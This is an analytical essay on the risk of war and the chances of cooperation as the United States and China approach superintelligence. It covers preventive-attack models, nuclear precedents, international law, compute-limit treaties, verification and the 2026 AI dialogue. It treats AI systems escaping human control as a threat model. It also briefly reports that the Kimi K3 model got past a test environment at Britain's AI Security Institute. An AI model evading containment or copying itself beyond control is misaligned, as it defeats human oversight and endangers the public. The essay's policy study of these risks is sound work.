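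Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now (p₁) and 0.8 next year (p₂), the discount factor δ is 0.9, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1 (c). Holding the disputed thing permanently is worth 10, so an immediate war is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole thing this year, worth 1. From next year the rival can demand 90 percent, because the declining state would accept a tenth rather than fight at worse odds. That tenth is worth 0.9 today, so waiting is worth at most 1.9. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war, but the rising state would have no reason to keep to it.

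The declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if neither side is wicked or mistaken about the other, and even if the declining state doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait, when Washington did not fear an Iraqi invasion of the United States but did fear what Iraq could demand if it controlled so much oil. Similarly, China might attack an American AI project because it expected to lose every later dispute over trade or Taiwan, even if it was sure that no American missile would ever land in China.

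*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to claim that war is a significant risk as one state approaches superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. Powell (2006) gives some support to that emphasis, finding that the different commitment problems Fearon describes share the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. An intelligence recursion could produce a larger and faster shift than any army has produced.

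Fear of losing control fits the model much less well. A rival can sincerely promise never to let its system escape, have every reason to keep the promise, and still fail. Disagreement about the risk is more often the obstacle to a deal. This fits Fearon's other explanation for war, in which each government knows things the other doesn't and may gain by misrepresenting them. A developer whose safety tests went badly would have reason to hide the results from a foreign government that might bomb it. A promise to pause would bring back a commitment problem, because a government that privately thought its system was safe could gain a lead by continuing in secret.

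### How the quality of intelligence decides the matter

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat it as the result of a choice to arm, which the other side may not detect. If a preventive war would do the declining state more harm than the shift in power, it lets the programme go ahead. If the shift would do more harm than the war and intelligence is good, the rising state expects detection and an attack, so it doesn't start the programme. War becomes likely when the shift is large and intelligence is poor, because the rising state may hope to finish in secret and the declining state may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

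In an invented example, a government values stopping a rival's AI programme at 40 and puts the harm from a war at 10. It should attack once it is more than 25 percent sure that the programme exists. If it values stopping the programme at 400, because it believes that superintelligence would settle the contest for good, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent. A government that expects more from AI therefore needs less evidence to justify an attack, and evidence about an intelligence recursion will probably be weak. But if the harm from the war would be 500, even certainty that the programme exists would not justify an attack, and nuclear weapons can make a war that harmful.

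### The RAND framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) adapts this tradition to AGI. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, describes them with quotations from the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

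1. The expected shift in the balance of power.
2. How well the available preventive strategies would work.
3. What those strategies would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will arrive quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because persuading a president that AI will transform the world may also persuade him that a rival's laboratory is worth bombing.

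The second variable depends on how the rival is building AGI. If it needs a few enormous data centres, an attacker can strike those. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, the ideas will survive in backups and researchers' memories, and the attacker would have to target people as well as buildings. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, propose dispersing and hardening data centres so that an attack would cost more and be less likely to work.

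The risks of an attack vary greatly with the method. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on AGI, considers what Washington might do if China got ahead. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. The damage from lower-risk methods is also the easiest for a developer to repair, so a government that started with sabotage might have to decide whether to go further after revealing its intentions.

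The United States and China have not fought each other directly since the Korean War, and each has a great deal to lose. But many officials in both countries take the possibility of a war over Taiwan seriously. A leader who is convinced that such a war is coming will compare an attack now with a later war on worse terms, rather than with peace.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it is less likely to dismiss the danger of a rival having it too. It may also have better weapons for the attack and less fear of the response. A state without AGI has more to fear, but it would be attacking a stronger opponent over an uncertain threat.

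If they are right, the most likely attacker would strike because it fears losing its dominance. It would be running the leading system, so it could not convincingly claim to be acting for safety.

Their "low" is a judgement, not a number, and the framework does not say how much weight to give each variable. Another RAND paper, listed in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, shows why a number would be hard to give. Uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Which effect is stronger may depend on the temperament of a few people.

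### What an attack would have to achieve

As with sabotage, delaying a rival's project may be enough for a state that fears weaponisation, because, as Delaney argues, the danger depends on the gap in capabilities rather than on who crosses some threshold first. The state could use the time to catch up, hide its submarines better or secure its command systems. But the attack would have to delay the rival for longer than retaliation delayed the attacker. If the difference was large enough, the attacker would take the lead, and the rival would then have the same reason to strike back.

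An attack is harder to justify by fear of losing control of AI than by fear of weaponisation. In an invented example, two projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic escape, so the risk of at least one escape is 19 percent. If one state permanently ends the other's project, the risk falls to 10 percent, all of it from the attacker's own laboratory. If the attack only delays the other project by a year and nobody learns anything about safety in that year, the total risk is still 19 percent, and the attack has only postponed part of it. Whatever the figures, an attacker that keeps building leaves part of the danger in place. A government that attacked purely out of fear of an escape ought to stop its own project too, and would then have to worry about projects in third countries.

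An attack could raise the risk of losing control of an AI system. If the damaged project rushed to make up for lost time and its risk rose to 20 percent, while the attacker rushed to exploit its advantage and its risk reached 15 percent, the combined risk would be 32 percent. Engineers who expected another strike might copy their model to several secret sites, giving a badly behaved system more places to run and more ways to escape. Bombs might also kill the people who knew how to contain the system.

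The case for an attack is strongest when a dangerous system is still inside one building and its operators can't or won't switch it off. Even then, the operators could probably stop it more effectively than an attacker could, since they know where the copies are and can cut the power without starting a war. It would be worth telephoning them first. An attack makes sense only if the call fails and the attacker is confident that the system is dangerous and that no copy has left the building.

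### What the nuclear cases suggest

The closest precedents are attacks, or plans for attacks, on nuclear programmes. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed one such plan from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage.

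In 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme because he thought a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October. American intelligence had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium site would not have stopped the test.

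The decision fits the RAND framework well, since the expected shift in power was modest and an attack looked uncertain to succeed and likely to have serious consequences. The outcome was also tolerable. China did not use its new weapons to conquer its neighbours, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. The case is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Robert Johnson's reasoning relied on China's bomb being small and America's arsenal enormous. An official who expected a rival to gain a strategic monopoly could accept Johnson's argument and still favour an attack.

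On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid probably made the danger worse. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it, and Iraq's interest in a weapon had lacked urgency and direction. After the raid Saddam Hussein put far more money and staff into a secret programme, which turned to enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered its size only after the 1991 Gulf War.

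Defenders of Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor can reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. Both sides can be right, because an attack can close one route to a weapon while making a government more determined to find another. Delaying Iraq by a decade was a real gain for Israel. A delay that drove a rival's programme into secrecy would be much worse for a state that feared an AI accident, because outsiders are least likely to test a secret programme.

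The recent strikes on Iran follow a similar pattern so far. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States then hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The physical damage was severe. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could then no longer verify where that uranium was.

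The attackers had therefore destroyed much of what they could observe, but they could no longer track some of what mattered most. Less than a year later the United States was at war with Iran. It is too early to say how the strikes affected Iran's long-term intentions, and wartime claims by any of the governments involved deserve caution. But it is already clear that inspections were lost, and losing them would matter at least as much with AI, because even a friendly inspector has trouble judging what an AI system can do.

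An AI developer that survived an attack would have good reasons to do what Iraq did. It could split its work between hidden sites, stop publishing and put the army in charge. Each step would make it harder for outsiders to notice safety problems. Military control could also make the system more likely to become a weapon, so an attack meant to prevent weaponisation might hasten it if the project recovered.

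An attack on an AI project could do less lasting damage than one on a uranium enrichment plant, because a thief or a nervous engineer can copy a model in hours. But a country that loses most of its advanced chips may struggle to replace them, especially if it depends on foreign factories. A strike could delay a Chinese project for longer than it would delay an American one if Washington also kept Beijing from buying new chips.

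### Why a nuclear-armed rival is different

China in 1964, Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's position in 1969 is a better comparison, because China already had a small arsenal when the two countries fought on their border that year. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Moscow never carried one out. Its hints may have been a bluff to get Beijing to negotiate, and China's few bombs were only one of several reasons for restraint. Still, no state has yet launched a major preventive attack on the strategic programme of a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

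*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, stresses this point in its reply to Stokes, saying that a strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. The editorial is partly propaganda, and it treats a study of options as a plan, although Stokes acknowledged the danger of escalation. But its central claim is correct, and it shows how such a study reads to people in the target country.

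The rival's nuclear arsenal works today, whatever superintelligence might do to it later, so an attacker would trade a possible future disaster for an immediate risk of nuclear war. Suppose the two would be equally bad, and the attacker thinks the rival's project has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. If an attack would certainly remove that danger, it is worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below 10 percent. If it would only halve the danger, the limit is 5 percent. In Fearon's example too, the declining state should rule out an attack once war costs more than 4, even though not attacking means giving up everything from the second year on.

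A rival could retaliate painfully without using nuclear weapons. According to TechRadar, Iran hit Amazon's data centres during its recent war with the United States. If Iran can do that with its resources, China certainly could, and the United States would lose more if the two countries bombed each other's data centres, because it has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. An American leader who feared that an AI would escape human control might accept that loss, since it would slow both countries down, but it would defeat the purpose of an attack meant to preserve an American lead.

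The victim of untraceable sabotage may blame the wrong country or mistake the damage for the start of a war, so this kind of attack is less safe than it looks.

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words strictly and think a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think states keep an older right to strike first when an attack is imminent.

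The usual definition of imminence comes from the *Caroline* case. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate to that need.

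Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, with the United States voting in favour. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that governments should broaden the idea of an imminent threat, because terrorists and rogue states may attack without visible preparation. Most governments have not accepted this broader view, which would help a state worried about AI justify an attack but would also help its rivals do the same. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres if the United States may bomb Chinese ones, and the broader view gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

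An unfinished system that a rival might one day use as a weapon falls far short of Webster's test. A finished one might meet it if there were good evidence that the rival was about to use the system for a disarming strike, and no other way to stop the strike. The law offers no remedy for a bad peace, the outcome that Fearon's declining state fears. Threatening a neighbour with force is illegal, but growing strong enough to win every future dispute is legal and does not give the neighbour a right to attack.

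Loss of control fits the timing of Webster's test better, because an escape could be hours away, but it fits the rest of Article 51 worse, because an accident is not obviously an armed attack by anyone. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether mines and missiles had been aimed specifically at the country claiming self-defence. An escaping AI might not be aimed at anyone. If the AI's agents were already causing deaths abroad and their home government was unwilling or unable to stop them, the victim state could use the argument that the United States and some other countries make for using force against terrorists on foreign soil. Many states reject that argument even for terrorists.

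A government could instead plead necessity, which sometimes excuses a state for breaking a rule to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the leaking oil. No country protested, and the UN's International Law Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck at sea, whereas a rival's laboratory would be a guarded building in a foreign country. Under the Commission's 2001 rules, necessity also can't excuse aggression, so a government that bombed the laboratory would probably be breaking the law even if it had correctly judged that the AI inside was about to escape.

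## Cooperating with a rival: safety knowledge, limits and diplomacy

A government that fears an AI might escape from a rival's laboratory could help the engineers there contain it instead of bombing the laboratory. Helping could benefit the government even if the rival gave nothing in return. If a safety method from California prevents an escape in Hangzhou, people in California are safer too.

Rivals have no common interest of this kind in each other's weapons, because no country becomes safer by improving the weapons aimed at it. Two rivals can still agree that neither will build a weapon, but unlike sharing safety knowledge, this requires each to give something up in return for the other doing the same, and to check that the other is complying.

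Better control can also make a rival's system more usable as a weapon. Helping still reduces expected harm if a typical escape would do the helper more harm than the hostile use it expects from a rival that keeps control. But a shared method may also let the rival finish sooner, which can cancel the gain. In the first worked example of this comparison, cutting the chance of an escape from 20 to 10 percent reduced expected harm from 44 to 37, assuming that the rival finished its system. If the shared method also raised the rival's chance of finishing from 50 to 60 percent, the help would not reduce expected harm, which would go from 22 to 22.2.

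### What the United States shared about nuclear weapons

American officials faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, which gave Soviet officials a chance to hear of them and build their own. The speech revealed little that would help the Soviet Union in a war, and Soviet locks could help prevent an unauthorised launch that might have killed millions of Americans.

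When China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because the details would have revealed too much about the design of American weapons. After 2001, the Bush administration spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. Most of the money paid for training and equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, while officials argued about whether they could share the locks themselves.

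Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that how easily rivals can share safety technology depends largely on how complex it is. Engineers can often reproduce a simple device once they know it works. A complex one takes practical experience that nobody can fully write down, so specialists from the two countries have to work side by side, and each may learn how the other's weapons are built. They will do this only if they trust one another, which takes weapons scientists years.

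Locks also have a military use. A government that trusts them can give weapons to more units and keep them closer to readiness, which makes its arsenal harder to destroy and quicker to fire. The problem is worse with AI, because a method that makes an agent follow its instructions also makes it a more effective weapon, whereas explaining locks to the Soviet Union did not make Soviet bombs work, since a bomb explodes without one.

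The largest programme of this sort began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme paid for safer rail cars, storage containers and the destruction of missiles and submarines. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they inherited. Over two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

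Some members of Congress objected that the money let Russia spend more of its own on new weapons. The objection had some merit, but American officials reduced the problem by paying for work that left Russia with fewer weapons or better-guarded ones. Conditions also favoured cooperation more than they do today, because Washington feared theft and accidents in Russia more than a Russian attack, and Moscow badly needed the money. Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation in late 2014, after it seized Crimea.

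A smaller exchange with China ended sooner. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together in the mid-1990s on ways to protect and account for nuclear material. The visits stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Whether or not each accusation was true, no American official wanted to defend inviting Chinese weapons scientists to the laboratories. A spy scandal could just as easily end cooperation on AI.

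### Which AI safety knowledge a rival could misuse

Safety research ranges from reporting accidents to retraining models, so a government can share some of it and withhold the rest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge each area by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to pursue together.

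Verification tools, such as hardware that proves how a chip has been used, do little to help anyone build a weapon. Neither government would trust an inspection device that the other had designed alone, so joint work on these tools has a benefit that ordinary safety research lacks. Protocols are procedures for tasks such as testing a model before release or isolating an agent that has broken out. A laboratory can describe how it isolates an agent without revealing how it built the agent.

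Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen has to contain some knowledge of how to design one. The two governments could keep the questions secret and instead compare results, or agree on how hard a tester should try to get a model to misbehave.

The methods that make a model follow instructions carry the most military risk, for the reasons that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give. But developers have already published many of them in papers that both Chinese and American engineers read, so trying to keep those methods secret protects nobody. The remaining decision is whether to share unpublished techniques from the leading laboratories, and the country that is ahead risks more by sharing those.

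If American experts helped a Chinese laboratory protect its models, both terrorists and American spies would find them harder to steal. The same help would make it harder for American officials to use sabotage as a last resort.

Sharing can also fail because the rival doesn't use what it receives. OpenAI mishandled the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, so ignorance of safety methods was not its only problem. A laboratory in a race might respond to a better containment method by testing less, which would speed up its work but leave it about as dangerous as before. Shared knowledge helps most when its recipients have time to apply it, and limits on development are one way to give them that time.

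### What a limit would have to count

Most proposals for a limit count what goes into building superintelligence, because inspectors can't measure superintelligence directly and would recognise it too late for a limit to work. Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which a few factories make, and engineers can estimate how many calculations a training run requires.

In 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty on this basis, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The ban would start at about a twentieth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Training new models of that kind would therefore be illegal,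 though people could keep using existing ones.

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored building. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five years, and a hidden stock of 1,000 could do it in a month. Inspectors would therefore have to find stocks that are tiny by industry standards, when the US government already struggles to track the chips it controls. American investigators were looking into possible chip smuggling in November 2026, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

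A fixed limit on computation also grows weaker as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that uses about 180 times as many today. The MIRI draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, as well as large training runs. The research ban is much harder to check, because researchers can develop better algorithms without a data centre large enough to show up in satellite images.

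Both governments would also argue about what counts as equal treatment. If each country froze its stock of chips, America's large advantage in computing power would become permanent. If both accepted the same ceiling on total computing power, the United States would give up far more. A cap on the size of a single training run would avoid part of this argument, because the largest permitted run would be the same in both countries. The United States could still do many more runs of that size, however.

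### Who would inspect, and what they would learn

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The owner would give inspectors a record of each training run, and the inspectors would check whether the copies saved on a random sample of chips matched it. Suppose a company secretly used 5 percent of its chips for a banned run. If inspectors examined 50 chips at random, they would have about a 92 percent chance of picking at least one that was used for that run. They could not find chips that the company had never declared, so the method also depends on tracking chips from the factory.

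Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control faces a general obstacle, because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Missile inspectors could learn where the missiles are and how to hit them, while AI inspectors could, among other things, copy the model itself. Shavit's method reduces this danger because an owner could let inspectors compare coded fingerprints of most saved copies of the model without handing over the copies.

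Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think a superintelligence project would be easy for inspectors to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which inspections have worked in the past. This seems to contradict Vaynman and Volpe, who find that the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical. Both views can be right about different projects. A secret government programme in its own data centre would be easy to distinguish from ordinary business, but a company that sold a popular assistant and used the same chips to automate its research would look like any other business. The leading American projects belong to companies of this kind.

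### What would happen after a breach

If one state breaks a limit on weapons, the other can build the weapon too, and both have a reason to comply because they expect this. Matching a violation makes little sense when states fear that an AI will escape human control, since a second unrestrained project adds a second chance of disaster. An agreement meant to prevent loss of control therefore needs some way of stopping the violator.

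MIRI's draft treaty accepts this conclusion. Members could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort by destroying the hardware. They could do this even to a country that had never signed, because an AI that escaped there would threaten them equally. A treaty among other countries can't make such an attack lawful, and between the United States and China it would carry all the dangers of a preventive strike. The violator would at least know in advance what counted as a breach, which MAIM has not yet made clear. Although MIRI wrote the draft mainly out of fear of losing control, a halt would also stop anyone from turning superintelligence into a weapon. It would do much less to limit military uses of existing AI.

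A joint project better addresses the fear of a rival's success. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose one international body with the sole right to build advanced AI, whose members would forbid everyone else to build it. No single state would own the result. The consortium could still lose control of its system, but without competitors it could work more slowly. It would need force against outsiders for the same reason as the MIRI coalition. The country that housed the computers might also be tempted to seize them.

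Katzke and Futerman rely much more on verification than on force. In their trust game, a state that can see its rival complying does not want to cheat. Their approach is therefore the least threatening of the three, but it also depends the most on what leaders believe. Proof of a rival's restraint would not stop a government that thought it could win safely.

### How the governments rank the two threats

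American leaders mostly talk about winning the AI race with China. In September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning about human extinction, a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess and pass AI safeguards. Johnson replied that hasty rules would make the country lose that race to China, which he called a threat to every American. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the American government does regard AI as risky, but puts technological competition first whenever it thinks about China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes all four.

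Congress is not unanimous. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But the Americans who control policy speak as if a rival's success were the greater danger.

Xi Jinping speaks more often of the other threat. He warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said in July that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework that Chinese regulators published in September 2024, which did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Under guidelines issued in May 2026, developers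 should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and users should keep the final decision.

These documents show that Chinese officials take an AI escape seriously enough to plan for one, but not how well Chinese laboratories follow the advice. Developers may commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed independent monitors inside companies. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

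Chinese officials also fear American weapons. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A security minister in Beijing has to consider what American intelligence agencies could do with Mythos, while an American reader might see it mainly as a warning about accidents because of its behaviour in the British tests.

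### Why Beijing refuses to slow down

China's foreign ministry rejected the call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, complaining of "narratives of threat". Xi might be expected to welcome a slowdown if he fears losing control, but according to Wang, the Chinese government sees it as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, so that they have room to slow down. This looks prudent to Washington, but Beijing is likely to see it as a request that China stay behind. A country that is behind has good reason to prefer safety rules that apply equally to everyone over a pause that keeps it there.

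The refusal is also weak evidence that Chinese warnings about loss of control are sincere. If the warnings were only a trick to hold America back, Chinese officials should have welcomed an American company's proposal to slow down. But Amodei's proposal included a demand for a lasting lead, so their rejection of it is little evidence of how they would respond to a fairer one.

Americans disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues reply that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 gives some support to this view, because it concentrates on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and offices. A government that expected superintelligence to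 be decisive within a few years would have less reason to care how widely offices used AI by 2030.

The evidence from chips is ambiguous. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 processors it is allowed to buy under licence. A government in a desperate hurry would probably want them. But Bessent attributes the low orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which a government preparing for a long race would also do. The Chinese army's interest in faster decisions also suggests competition, though not necessarily for superintelligence.

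Part of the disagreement over whether China is racing is about what "racing" means. China is plainly competing to lead in AI products, chips and military uses, but racing to superintelligence would mean accepting large risks to get there first. A secret effort is possible, though China has so much less computing power than the United States that the government would probably have to take chips from its own companies, and their engineers and customers would notice. An American policy that assumes a Chinese crash programme therefore needs better evidence than the public has seen.

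### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced an agreement to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm it.

The talks took shape in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that they agreed on a formal dialogue and a hotline for safety incidents, and that Bessent gave runaway agents and non-state actors as examples of the main risks. Neither example involves one government using AI against the other, so the two men had started with dangers that both governments have an interest in preventing.

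On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, throughout. Neither text limits what anyone may build. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

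A channel is only useful if the officials at each end have something to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report to each other, and employ technical staff to run the system. He suggests that an agent's unauthorised entry into the other country's websites could be one trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, because the other side could otherwise mistake it for an attack. No government would report its own attack, so after an attack the channel would mostly carry accusations and denials.

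The first use has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement didn't reduce either side's military strength. But a telephone line can't help much if one government treats answering it as a concession. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

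The next steps were modest. *US-China AI cooperation and competition (2026)* reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to the protocol work that Bucknall and his co-authors consider suitable for rivals. Six days later, while the two governments were preparing to discuss a shared danger, the US Commerce Department tried to keep China behind by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

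When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limit on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

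Even a firm promise of this kind would leave most of each threat in place. A general who ordered a disarming strike planned by an AI would not break the promise, because a human had made the decision. Nor would the promise cover an AI agent that escaped from a company's laboratory. It is better suited to cases in between, such as an automated defence that opens fire while leaders are trying to end a crisis.

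The governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, as part of their trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before the session, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides discuss what developers should have to do before they release a system. Such duties would restrain companies in both countries without requiring either government to reveal its military projects.

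The US government still puts staying ahead in AI first, and in October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate that effort. The force's officials have since met the companies that signed a voluntary safety accord in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The auditors could become a source of the incident reports that the channel needs, though the accord does not legally oblige companies to provide them.

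Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he suggests that Trump feels free to approve the talks because he is confident America is ahead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks just as both countries were running systems that might escape.
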